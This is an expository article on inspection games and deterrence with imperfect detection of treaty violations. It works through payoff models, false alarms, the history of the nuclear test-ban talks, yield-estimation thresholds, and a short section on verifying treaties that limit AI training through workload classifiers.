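# Inspection games and deterrence with imperfect detection of treaty violations

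## Treaty inspection as a game between inspector and inspectee

An inspection game is a mathematical model of the contest between an inspector that checks compliance with a rule and an inspectee that may gain by breaking it. The rule can be an arms-control treaty, a tax law, a pollution limit or the duty to buy a train ticket. The inspector usually has too few people or instruments to check everything, and the evidence may be ambiguous. The inspectee plans any violation with the inspection in mind, so the analysis uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, define the analyst's task as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces the inspectee to comply.

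### Players, payoffs and errors

The inspector checks whether the inspectee is complying with the treaty. The standard example of an inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The inspectee might be a state that runs a reactor and has promised not to build a bomb. Some authors call the inspectee the "operator".

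A payoff is a number that expresses how much a party values an outcome. An inspection ends with an alarm or without one, and the inspectee has either complied or violated, so the inspectee has four payoffs. In a simple numerical example they are:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | V = 10 | D = 0 |
| Inspectee complies | C = 6 | F = −2 |

The inspectee would most like to cheat undetected (V), and prefers undisturbed compliance (C) to getting caught (D). Doubling all four payoffs, or adding a constant to each, changes no decision because only the relative gaps between them matter. The payoff for compliance met by a false alarm (F) is low because we assume the inspectee suffers from the accusation without having gained anything from a violation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) assumes instead that a false alarm hurts the inspectee less than a detected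 violation does, which fits a regime where a follow-up inquiry soon clears the innocent.

Two probabilities describe the quality of the inspection. The detection probability, p_D, is the chance that a violation triggers an alarm. The false-alarm probability, p_F, is the chance of an alarm when the inspectee complies. If p_F is 0.1, one compliant period in ten ends in an accusation. Much of the literature uses α for p_F and β for the chance of a missed violation, 1 − p_D.

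An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. With p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1, the inspectee's expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from violation and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2 from compliance. An inspectee that cares only about these payoffs therefore complies, since compliance has the slightly higher expected payoff. The deterrence condition generalizes this comparison to any payoffs and error rates.

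A party uses a mixed strategy when it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as checking one passenger in twenty. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. Avenhaus illustrates both with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If nobody checks tickets, passengers ride without paying. If passengers don't pay, checking them brings in fines, so the inspector checks everyone. Then everyone pays, and the checks waste money. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium must be mixed.

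A passenger who pays loses the fare f, while one who does not pay loses the fine b with probability p, the frequency of checks. The two options cost the same on average when p = f/b. If each check costs the inspector e, the inspector breaks even when the share of passengers riding free is e/b. With an illustrative fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and a cost of 1.50 euros per check, the inspector checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2.5 percent of all passengers ride free.

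Avenhaus found that the Munich figures roughly matched the formula for the frequency of checks. The fines, however, covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in equilibrium they would cover all of it. The shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors and slipped away, so the checks were not truly random.

Some cheating remains in this equilibrium. A transport company can tolerate a cheating rate of 2.5 percent, but the parties to a ban on nuclear weapons want no cheating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can, in theory, deter all cheating by announcing an inspection plan in advance and being bound by it.

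### Testing against chance and testing against a violator

An inspector uses a measurement with some error to judge between two hypotheses, that the inspectee complied and that it did not. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain how this problem differs from the ordinary statistical test it resembles. The inspectee decides which hypothesis is true, whereas in an ordinary test this is a state of nature, fixed before anyone measures anything.

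In factory testing, a worse test misses more faults but doesn't change how many machines are faulty. If 20 of 1,000 machines have a fault, a test that catches half of the faults misses 10, and one that catches 40% misses 12. Under a treaty, a worse test can also change whether the inspectee violates. If p_D falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the treaty example, with p_F still at 0.1, the expected payoff from violation rises from 5 to 6 while compliance still brings 5.2, so the inspectee switches from never violating to always violating. A false alarm in a factory requires a second test, but under a treaty it also reduces the incentive to comply. If p_D stays at 0.5 but p_F doubles to 0.2, the expected payoff from compliance falls to 4.4, below the 5 from violation, and the inspectee again does better by violating.

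The violator also chooses when to violate. Rothenstein and Zamir contrast two older models of inspection over time. In Derman's, a machine breaks down at random and the inspector looks for the cheapest schedule of checks. Diamond's replaces the machine with a person who knows how inspectors think. Both sides then have to randomise their timing. If the inspection date were fixed, the violator would start just after it, making the inspection useless. A fixed violation date would be just as bad for the violator, because the inspector would arrive a moment later.

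Finally, the violator can influence the evidence. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, allowed for an inspectee who tampers with the collection of items or events from which the inspector draws a sample. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this as the defining feature of the problem, which extends hypothesis testing and becomes a game because an inspectee who wants to hide illegal actions can manipulate the data. p_D therefore depends on the violator's behavior as well as the instrument. A detector that catches nine in ten careless violations may catch far fewer careful ones, and a test on careless violations will not reveal the difference.

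Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) use the same criterion to define the field in *Inspection Games over Time*. They exclude quality control because it involves no adversary, and the hunt for an enemy submarine because the adversary breaks no agreement by hiding.

Officials and political scientists have often objected that this approach presumes bad faith in states that have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show compliance to be an equilibrium without calculating what the state would gain or lose by deviating. The analyst assumes that the state could cheat and works out whether it would want to. This reply seems right, but the calculation is only as reliable as the analyst's guess at the state's payoffs.

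### From test bans to chemical weapons

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) commissioned the first serious game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s, while it was working on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues divide the work on arms control into three phases.

From about 1961 to 1968, the studies dealt mainly with a test ban and emphasized game theory more than measurement error. In a RAND Corporation memorandum from this period, Dresher studied how to allocate a fixed number of inspections over a longer sequence of events, such as earth tremors that might be explosions. His game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side loses the other gains. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits Michael Maschler with dropping that restriction in 1966. This matters for deterrence because a false alarm typically harms both sides,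 and a zero-sum game cannot represent a shared loss.

Inspectors under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 rely on material accountancy, in which they compare the amount of nuclear material implied by a plant's records with the amount they measure. Measurements of tonnes of material are never exact, so the two figures differ even when no material has been diverted, and someone has to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm. Between 1968 and about 1985, researchers therefore added statistical decision theory to their models to account for the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger quote a 1972 IAEA document in which the stated aim of these safeguards was to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

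The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on missiles, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention, all concluded after 1985, had a much wider reach than earlier agreements. In the same years, Iraq and North Korea gave the impression that the NPT system had failed. Modellers began to study how technical findings relate to political decisions. *Timely inspection and deterrence* later added a critical time, the longest the inspector can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose.

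The literature has since grown faster than its usefulness to inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger complain that many published models have poorly documented assumptions, so practitioners can hardly tell whether a model describes their own case.

### Three inspections or seven

Test-ban talks between the United States and the Soviet Union prompted the first models of inspection games. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The two governments argued for years about how many visits a year this required, a question the models cannot settle.

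The number of inspections the United States sought kept falling. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that it was 20 in the early 1960s, a number meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. Later the Kennedy administration treated 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev usually offered 2 or 3 and regarded anything more as spying. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet negotiators came away from two informal conversations in 1962 believing that the American delegate, Arthur Dean, would accept 2 to 4 inspections, but Dean insisted that the figure had been 8 to 10.

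By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave a technical reason in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), which was that a new estimate had cut the expected number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. But he also told the senators that no particular number was the key to effectiveness and that no system could be foolproof. He said the system had to deter violations, and any that went undetected had to be too small to upset the military balance.

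Officials had privately tried to estimate what the inspections would achieve. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that ACDA's director, William Foster, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought that intelligence might explain up to half of them. If 25 remained, seven random inspections would have a 28 percent chance of covering any given event, and three would have a 12 percent chance.

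Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that finding a violation depended on four probabilities: that instruments detect the event, that the inspectors select it from among the others, that the area they search includes the test site, and that they find the evidence once there. Because all four must happen, even moderate probabilities multiply to a small one. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith, a military staff officer, calculated a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections a year under fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six under fairly liberal ones. He doubted that either figure would convince the American public.

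Foster was still content with six inspections. His staff thought that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but that a series long enough to be useful would risk discovery. So Smith and Foster applied different standards to much the same seismology. Smith considered the chance of proving a violation, while Foster considered the chance of hiding a worthwhile programme.

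Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both numbers, three and seven, political judgments about how much residual uncertainty a government should accept. Rusk's testimony qualifies this a little, since the earthquake estimate did change the American number. It could do so only because Washington had already decided to tie inspections to the count of unidentified events. Soviet negotiators rejected that link, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* shows. Seismic data could not determine what share of the events to inspect or what risk of missing a violation to accept.

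The payoffs were also in dispute. If secret underground tests could not alter the military balance, as some American officials argued, then V was barely above C and a modest p_D would deter violations. For the Soviet Union, each visit lowered C, because inspectors might see how weak the country was; Khrushchev later admitted this in his memoirs. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty that the two governments and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

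### Telling AI training from permitted computing

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty raise a similar problem of identification. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. An agreement might forbid or cap large training runs but leave inference, scientific computing and commercial services unrestricted. The restricted and permitted work can run on the same chips in the same building. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector cannot determine what the chips are doing by counting them.

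A workload classifier is a program that uses outside measurements, such as the power that the chips draw, to infer whether a workload is a forbidden training run. Its advantage is that the inspector need not read the inspectee's code or data, which a company or a government would guard much as Khrushchev guarded Soviet territory. As before, its quality depends on p_D, the chance that it flags a forbidden training run, and p_F, the chance that it flags permitted work.

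Here too the inspectee can shape the evidence, for example by making a training run's power draw resemble that of another workload. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat the monitoring, and judge that classifying workloads from power draw and similar non-invasive measurements is likely to be difficult. They think it would be more feasible if the inspectee granted temporary access to its code, because the inspector could then collect correctly labelled examples of the workloads the chips actually run.

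## Working out how much detection deters a violation

To deter cheating, a treaty must make a state expect a lower payoff from violating it than from complying. This is possible even if some violations go undetected, as some will with both seismic monitoring and workload classifiers. The detection probability needed depends on how often the inspector accuses a compliant state and on the state's four payoffs, which are for violating or complying, with or without being accused.

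### The deterrence condition

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, works out the condition for deterrence under a treaty that caps the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests. The inspector estimates the yield of each test and challenges the inspectee if the estimate exceeds a chosen value. The inspectee, knowing the payoffs and error rates, decides whether to comply.

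An inspectee that complies receives C if no alarm follows and F if one does. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p_F)C + p_F F = C − p_F(C − F),

which is the value of undisturbed compliance less the average cost of false accusations. An inspectee that violates receives V or D, and expects

(1 − p_D)V + p_D D = V − p_D(V − D),

the value of an undetected violation less the average cost of detection. Compliance pays better when C − p_F(C − F) is larger than V − p_D(V − D). Moving the terms around gives the deterrence condition:

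p_D(V − D) > (V − C) + p_F(C − F).

The left side is a violator's average loss from detection. For the inspectee to comply, this loss must exceed the temptation to cheat, V − C, plus a complying state's average loss from false alarms. Weissenberger writes x for p_D and y for 1 − p_F, and defines "deterrence" as the expected payoff from complying minus the expected payoff from violating, so the inspectee complies when deterrence is positive.

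With V = 10, C = 6, D = 0 and F = −2, the condition is 10p_D > 4 + 8p_F, or

p_D > 0.4 + 0.8p_F.

If the inspector never raises a false alarm, any detection probability above 40 percent deters a violation. If one compliant period in ten ends in a false alarm, the threshold rises to 48 percent. A system with p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1 is two percentage points above that threshold, which is why compliance came out only slightly ahead in the earlier comparison.

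A bigger prize raises the detection probability needed to deter a violation. If V is 14 and the other payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes 14p_D > 8 + 8p_F, or p_D > 0.571 + 0.571p_F. The inspector needs a detection probability of about 57 percent without false alarms and 63 percent with a false-alarm probability of 10 percent.

So a system can deter while missing about half of all violations. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) cites a scale that US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in 1979, on which "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation and "low" meant 10 to 50 percent. Deterrence in the example requires a chance of about 48 percent, which counts as low. The scale measures how sure the inspector can be of catching a violation and does not account for what the violator stands to gain or lose.

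### The deterrence region

The deterrence condition can be drawn on a graph with p_F on the horizontal axis and p_D on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A monitoring system with a fixed alarm threshold is a single point on this graph, and a perfect system is at the top left corner. In the example, the condition is a straight line that rises from the left edge at p_D = 0.4 to the top edge at p_F = 0.75. The triangle above the line is the deterrence region. The inspectee complies if the system is inside this region and violates if it is below the line.

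Raising V to 14 lifts the left end of the line to 0.571. The right end doesn't move because it lies on the top edge, where detection is certain and the violator never collects V. A larger V therefore removes systems with mediocre detection from the region but keeps those that detect nearly everything.

On the diagonal of the graph, where p_D equals p_F, alarms carry no information, as when an inspector accuses by tossing a coin. In the example, the whole diagonal lies below the line, so accusing at random never deters. O'Neill uses the end of the diagonal, where the inspector always accuses, to explain why a detection rate alone is a poor measure of quality. Such an inspector has a perfect detection rate but also accuses every innocent party. In the example, the inspectee would then get −2 from complying and 0 from violating.

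The inspector can choose only among the pairs of p_D and p_F that its alarm thresholds produce, and lowering the threshold raises both probabilities. How to choose among these pairs is a separate problem. If no threshold puts the system inside the triangle, the system cannot deter that inspectee.

### False alarms

Because false alarms make compliance less attractive, each extra percentage point of p_F in the example requires another 0.8 points of p_D to deter a violation. Once p_F exceeds 75 percent, even certain detection does not deter a violation, because complying is then worth less on average than being caught violating.

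The damage a false alarm does depends on what follows it. Weissenberger ranks F below D, reasoning that a violator keeps some of what it gained even if the inspector challenges it. Avenhaus adopts the opposite ranking, under which false alarms do much less damage. Suppose that an inquiry clears an innocent state but lowers its payoff by only 2, so that F is 4 instead of −2. The required detection probability falls to 0.4 + 0.2p_F, which is 44 percent at a false-alarm probability of 20 percent, compared with 56 percent before. The inspector could even raise the alarm every time and still deter a violation, because each alarm would start an inquiry that distinguishes the guilty from the innocent.

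Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, say that reversing the ranking would not affect their main results. The inequality has the same form under either ranking, but the amount of detection it requires can differ considerably.

The United States wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear forces to allow short-notice visits to places where one side suspects hidden weapons. Satellites and electronic eavesdropping raise the suspicion, and the visit is supposed to settle it. A visit nearly always clears an innocent inspectee, so the probability of a false alarm, p_F, falls. The effect on the probability of detection, p_D, is less certain. Inspectors may find something the satellites missed. But the inspectee may also refuse entry, or move or hide the weapons before the visit, and if the visit finds nothing, the inspector can't justify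 an accusation.

Lippitz and Strait conclude that visits can strengthen deterrence even if they somewhat reduce the probability of detection. In the running example, suppose that satellites alone give p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.2. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of 56 percent, so the inspectee violates. If visits cut p_F to 0.02 but also lower p_D to 0.45, the requirement drops to just under 42 percent, and the inspectee complies even though a violation would be less likely to be detected.

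Accusing more readily raises p_D but can also weaken confidence in the treaty. According to a study of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), verification is meant both to deter violations and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. Too much emphasis on guaranteed detection undermines that confidence by overloading the system with ambiguities and suspicions.

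### Violations that pay even after detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Ikle considers four consequences, which together determine D: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

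Restoration alone may be a weak penalty. Suppose that having no treaty is worth 3 to the inspectee, and that the injured country responds to a detected violation only by leaving the treaty and rebuilding its forces. D is then 3 instead of 0, and the condition becomes 7p_D > 4 + 8p_F. With a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, the inspector needs a detection probability of 69 percent, up from 48 percent.

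A violator that is caught may also keep a lead from its secret programme. If that brings D to 5, the required detection probability at the same false-alarm probability is 96 percent, and no system with p_F above 12.5 percent deters. At D = 6 the deterrence region disappears, because getting caught is then as good as complying. Weissenberger's general rule is that a deterrence region exists only if the inspectee values undisturbed compliance more than a detected violation (C > D) and an undetected violation more than a detected one (V > D). Where C does not exceed D, better instruments cannot deter a violation, and the parties have to make the response harsher or the treaty more valuable.

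A harsher response lowers the detection probability needed to deter a violation. With D at −10 and a 10 percent false-alarm probability, the required detection probability is only 24 percent, provided the inspectee believes the other parties would carry out the response.

A very large gain from violation makes deterrence nearly as difficult as a weak penalty does. If V is 100 and the other payoffs keep their original values, the inspector needs to detect about 95 percent of violations to deter them. A p_D below 1 can still deter, but the required value may be higher than any real instrument can reach.

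### Whether a state would join

A state can also stay out of the treaty, so the deterrence condition is not enough. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, treats both whether an agreement is desirable and what it takes to maintain one when no third party enforces it. For an inspectee that means to comply, joining is worthwhile if its expected payoff from compliance exceeds its payoff without a treaty, N:

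C − p_F(C − F) > N.

This is the participation constraint. With N = 3, the example gives 6 − 8p_F > 3, so the inspectee participates only if the false-alarm probability is below 37.5 percent. The constraint excludes the right-hand part of the deterrence region. At that boundary, the inspector would need to detect 70 percent of violations.

The participation constraint does not contain p_D, because the probability of detection matters only to a state that intends to cheat. If p_D is only 0.3, signing and then cheating is worth 7, more than staying out or complying. When detection is poor, a signature is therefore weak evidence that a state intends to comply.

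Inspections also burden the host, and Lippitz and Strait mention the expense and the loss of sensitive information. Suppose this burden lowers the inspectee's payoff by 1 whether or not it complies and whether or not an alarm follows. The gaps between its four payoffs stay the same, so the deterrence condition does not change. But the participation constraint tightens, and the highest tolerable false-alarm probability drops from 37.5 to 25 percent. With a burden of 3, the state would gain nothing from joining even if the inspector never made a mistake. Khrushchev was objecting to this kind of burden when he complained that inspection was a cover for spying, and more accurate seismometers could address his objection only by reducing the number of visits.

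Penalties can bring the two conditions into conflict. Suppose every alarm carries an extra penalty P, and the inspector cannot tell whether the party it punishes is guilty. The penalty lowers D and F by the same amount. It strengthens deterrence if p_D is larger than p_F, because violators then incur it more often than compliers. But it also makes compliance worth less, so fewer states will want to join.

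Suppose p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.2. The two inequalities then require the extra penalty P to be above 2 to deter cheating and below 7 to keep joining worthwhile for the inspectee. If p_F rises to 0.25, both limits equal 4, so no penalty satisfies both conditions. At 0.3, the conditions are further apart, because deterrence requires a penalty above 7 but the inspectee would refuse to join with one above 2. Reducing false alarms relaxes both conditions. An inquiry that spares the innocent also relaxes both, because the penalty then lowers D but not F.

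The payoff without a treaty also differs from state to state. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two powers that might agree to restrict AI development and verify the agreement with devices built into AI chips. They value cooperation at 1 for each power, and value both losing an AI race and a catastrophe that harms both sides at 0. If winning is worth 1.5, the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and one power has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, that power expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. This is more than it would get from cooperating, so it would stay out of the agreement. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, it would expect 0.96 from racing and would join. Aarne and Petrie add that the weaker side could offer concessions until the leader valued cooperation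 enough to join.

### Estimating the payoffs

Only the relative gaps between the four payoffs matter, so Lippitz and Strait give the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The analyst then has to judge only where undisturbed compliance (C) and a detected violation (D) lie between those values. In the running example, V becomes 1 and F becomes 0, which puts C at about 0.67 and D at about 0.17.

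To estimate such values for weapons, Lippitz and Strait express military benefits in money. For each mission, they imagine the sum that a government would value as much for other programmes as it values the weapons that fulfil the mission. They assume that a state fills its most important missions first, so each additional weapon adds less value than the one before. They then subtract the costs, which include a new factory for each large batch and a fixed amount for each weapon. Without a limit, a state would build the number of weapons that gives the greatest net value. V is the net value at that number, and C is the net value at the treaty limit.

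Hiding the extra weapons adds to their cost. A state may have to spread production over many small sites to avoid a concentration of activity visible to satellites, and short-notice visits would force it to take more precautions. These expenses lower both V and D, because the violator pays them whether or not it is caught. If concealment costs 2 in the running example, the requirement falls from 0.4 + 0.8p_F to 0.2 + 0.8p_F. With a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, the requirement falls from 48 percent to 28 percent. An inspection regime can therefore deter violations by making concealment expensive, even if it detects no more than before.

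The method leaves out political value, such as prestige or leverage over neighbours, and it assumes that the other side keeps to the limits. It also requires knowing how a foreign government ranks its military missions. O'Neill's survey of research on verification found few attempts outside government agencies to put a value on cheating. The studies it names used simulated nuclear exchanges to estimate how much the United States would lose from a Soviet violation. V, by contrast, is what the violation would be worth to the Soviet Union, and O'Neill remarks on the lack of work from that side's point of view.

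### Working with uncertain payoffs

One objection to these models is that nobody can know a state's payoffs. A government consists of factions that disagree, and its values change with events. Modelers largely concede this. Lippitz and Strait say that defining the deterrence region precisely is "not possible and probably not appropriate". O'Neill wants insight from a model, not numerical predictions. Gan (2026), who models a pause in AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes values for the national payoffs because no evidence is available to guide the choice.

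Given this objection, analysts cannot settle on a single figure for the necessary detection probability, but they can still show how it changes across a range of payoffs. Suppose they accept C = 6 but disagree about the rest. Some put V at 8 and others at 14, some put D at 0 and others at 3, and some put F at −2 and others at 4.

| Payoffs, with C = 6 | p_D needed if p_F = 0 | p_D needed if p_F = 10% | p_D needed if p_F = 20% |
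|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, D = 0, F = −2 | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| V = 8, D = 0, F = −2 | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| V = 14, D = 0, F = −2 | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| V = 10, D = 3, F = −2 | 57% | 69% | 80% |
| V = 10, D = 0, F = 4 | 40% | 42% | 44% |
| Most favourable: V = 8, D = 0, F = 4 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Least favourable: V = 14, D = 3, F = −2 | 73% | 80% | 87% |

At a false-alarm probability of 10 percent, a system that detects more than 80 percent of violations would deter under every combination of payoffs the analysts consider possible, and one that detects less than 28 percent would deter under none. Between those figures, deterrence depends on the payoffs, and the table shows which disagreements about them are worth pursuing. At a false-alarm probability of 20 percent, raising D from 0 to 3 has a larger effect than raising V from 10 to 14, although the two changes have the same effect when there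 are no false alarms.

Aarne and Petrie give reasons for the limits of their range. They assume that winning an AI race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation. This figure is a compromise between two views a state might hold. If states value extra resources in proportion to their amount, the figure would be between 2 and 10, and if they care little for anything beyond their present position, it would be near 1. Aarne and Petrie also assume at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in a race. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they reason that a race without coordination would be more dangerous than the average future.

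On those assumptions, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the violator's chance of winning the race that follows exceeds 74 percent. If an undetected violator always wins unless catastrophe intervenes, and a detected one has an even chance, the inspector needs to detect 52 percent of violations, ignoring false alarms. Raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 increases the required detection rate to 89 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is also raised, from 10 to 33 percent, the required rate is 51 percent. Aarne and Petrie warn that their result is sensitive to the value of winning. Their argument for 1.5 is reasonable but thin, and a state that expected a decisive and lasting advantage might well put the value higher.

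Another way to handle doubtful payoffs is to run the calculation backwards. Without false alarms, the deterrence condition amounts to

(V − C) / (C − D) < p_D / (1 − p_D).

The left side is the ratio of a state's gain from cheating undetected to its loss from getting caught, so a given detection probability deters every state for which this ratio is small enough. Foster's estimates from the test-ban talks were 28 percent for seven inspections a year and 12 percent for three. If a visit to the right place always produced proof, seven inspections would deter a state whose gain from one secret test was less than 39 percent of its loss from exposure. With three inspections, the threshold would fall to 14 percent. At Smith's figure of 1 in 100, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain. Officials can argue about such a ratio more easily than about payoffs on an abstract scale.

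Analysts can also treat the inspectee's gain from successful cheating as a random quantity, as O'Neill does for an inspector who does not know it. In the running example, suppose that V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 6 and 14. With p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1, the inspectee complies if V is below 10.4, which has a probability of 55 percent. Increasing p_D to 0.6 raises the threshold to 13 and the probability of compliance to 88 percent. When V is uncertain, the probability of compliance rises gradually as detection improves, instead of jumping at the edge of the deterrence region.

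Weissenberger divides inspectees into three types. A deterrable state would like to cheat, but some setting of the monitoring system dissuades it. A violator cheats whatever the inspector does, either because it prefers getting caught to complying or because the available system is too weak. A complier keeps the treaty without any threat. If the inspector is sure that it does not face a violator, it can decide whether to verify by weighing the cheating that verification would deter against the false alarms it would produce. Suppose that p_F is 10 percent and that a false alarm is half as bad for the inspector as a missed violation. Verification is worthwhile if the chance of facing a deterrable state exceeds 5 percent. Even a fairly trusting inspector would put the chance above that, though the calculation leaves out the expense of the inspections.

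An inspector that distrusts all estimates of payoffs can assume that the inspectee will violate the treaty, and then look for the plan that detects the violation soonest. According to the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the best plan then depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, while political payoffs matter once the aim is deterrence. This simplifies the inspector's work, but a government cannot use this approach to judge whether the best available plan is good enough to justify signing the treaty.

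## Choosing the threshold for raising an alarm

Monitoring instruments usually give a number, such as the estimated size of an explosion, rather than a clear yes or no. The inspector has to decide how high that number must be before accusing the inspectee. The same instruments can deter a violation at one threshold but not at another.

### The detection curve

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the yield from the strength of the seismic waves, and two tests of the same yield can produce different estimates. In Weissenberger's model of such a treaty, lowering the alarm threshold from very high to very low raises both the detection probability p_D and the false alarm probability p_F from 0 to 1. The resulting pairs of p_D and p_F form the detection curve, also called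 the ROC curve. The inspector chooses one pair, called the operating point, by setting the threshold.

Bradford and Sokkappa, in *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties*, give formulas for such a curve. They assume that the logarithm of the estimated yield follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true yield. An uncertainty factor U describes the spread: 95 percent of estimates lie between the true yield divided by U and the true yield multiplied by U. Let T be the treaty limit, S the yield of an illegal test and L the alarm threshold. For a single test,

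p_F = 1 − Φ(1.96 ln(L/T) / ln U)

p_D = Φ(1.96 ln(S/L) / ln U),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The formula for p_F assumes that a compliant state tests right at the limit. Smaller tests would cause fewer false alarms.

In 1987 the US Defense Department put the uncertainty of its estimates of Soviet yields at about a factor of 2. The table uses that figure in the formulas, with a legal test of 150 kilotons and an illegal test of 300 kilotons. The last column shows the detection probability needed for deterrence if V = 10, C = 6, D = 0 and F = −2.

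| Alarm threshold | p_F | p_D | p_D needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 87% | 57% |
| 250 kt | 7% | 70% | 46% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% | 42% |
| 350 kt | 0.8% | 33% | 41% |

Any threshold between 150 and about 324 kilotons deters the illegal test. The inspector could even set the threshold slightly above the yield of the test it wants to prevent.

However, each size of violation has its own curve. With the threshold at 300 kilotons, a 200-kiloton test would trigger an alarm just 13 percent of the time, so the inspector could deter it only if V were below about 6.6. Bradford and Sokkappa therefore ask the analyst to specify a "minimum significant violation", the smallest amount of illegal testing that would harm the inspector's security. Smaller violations may go undeterred because they are assumed not to matter.

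The probabilities of false accusation and detection also rise with the number of tests. At a threshold of 300 kilotons, a state that conducts ten legal tests at the limit has a 22 percent chance of at least one false accusation, compared with 2.5 percent for a single test. A state that conducts three illegal tests of 300 kilotons has an 88 percent chance of being detected at least once, compared with 50 percent for one test. If the payoffs refer to a whole testing programme, the deterrence condition must use the probabilities for the whole programme.

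American officials argued about the factor-of-2 uncertainty in yield estimates without always saying what threshold they had in mind. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, called this misleading, because fewer than 1 in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would produce an estimate of 150 or less. The chance that three such tests would all produce estimates that low was about 1 in 64,000.

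That reply is correct for an inspector that challenges every estimate above 150 kilotons, but such an inspector would also challenge half of all legal tests conducted at the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimates above 150 kilotons, as did roughly the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same methods. If the inspector waited for an estimate above 300 kilotons, it would make few false accusations but would miss half of the 300-kiloton tests.

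The formulas also assume that estimates are right on average. The rock under the Soviet test site transmits seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so Soviet explosions look larger than they are unless seismologists correct for the difference. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed poor corrections for false claims that the Soviet Union had cheated. If estimates run 30 percent too high and the threshold is 200 kilotons, a test at the limit triggers an alarm 47 percent of the time, while the inspector thinks that p_F is 21 percent.

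A systematic error in the other direction would help a violator that knew about it. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes this from random error, which a violator cannot exploit because it cannot predict which tests will produce low estimates. A violator could still gamble on random error, but the deterrence condition already accounts for that gamble through p_D. Explosions of known yield at the test site would let seismologists measure the systematic error and remove most of it.

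The Office also warns against treating the 95 percent confidence level as a standard for adequate verification. Seismologists use that level by convention to compare methods.

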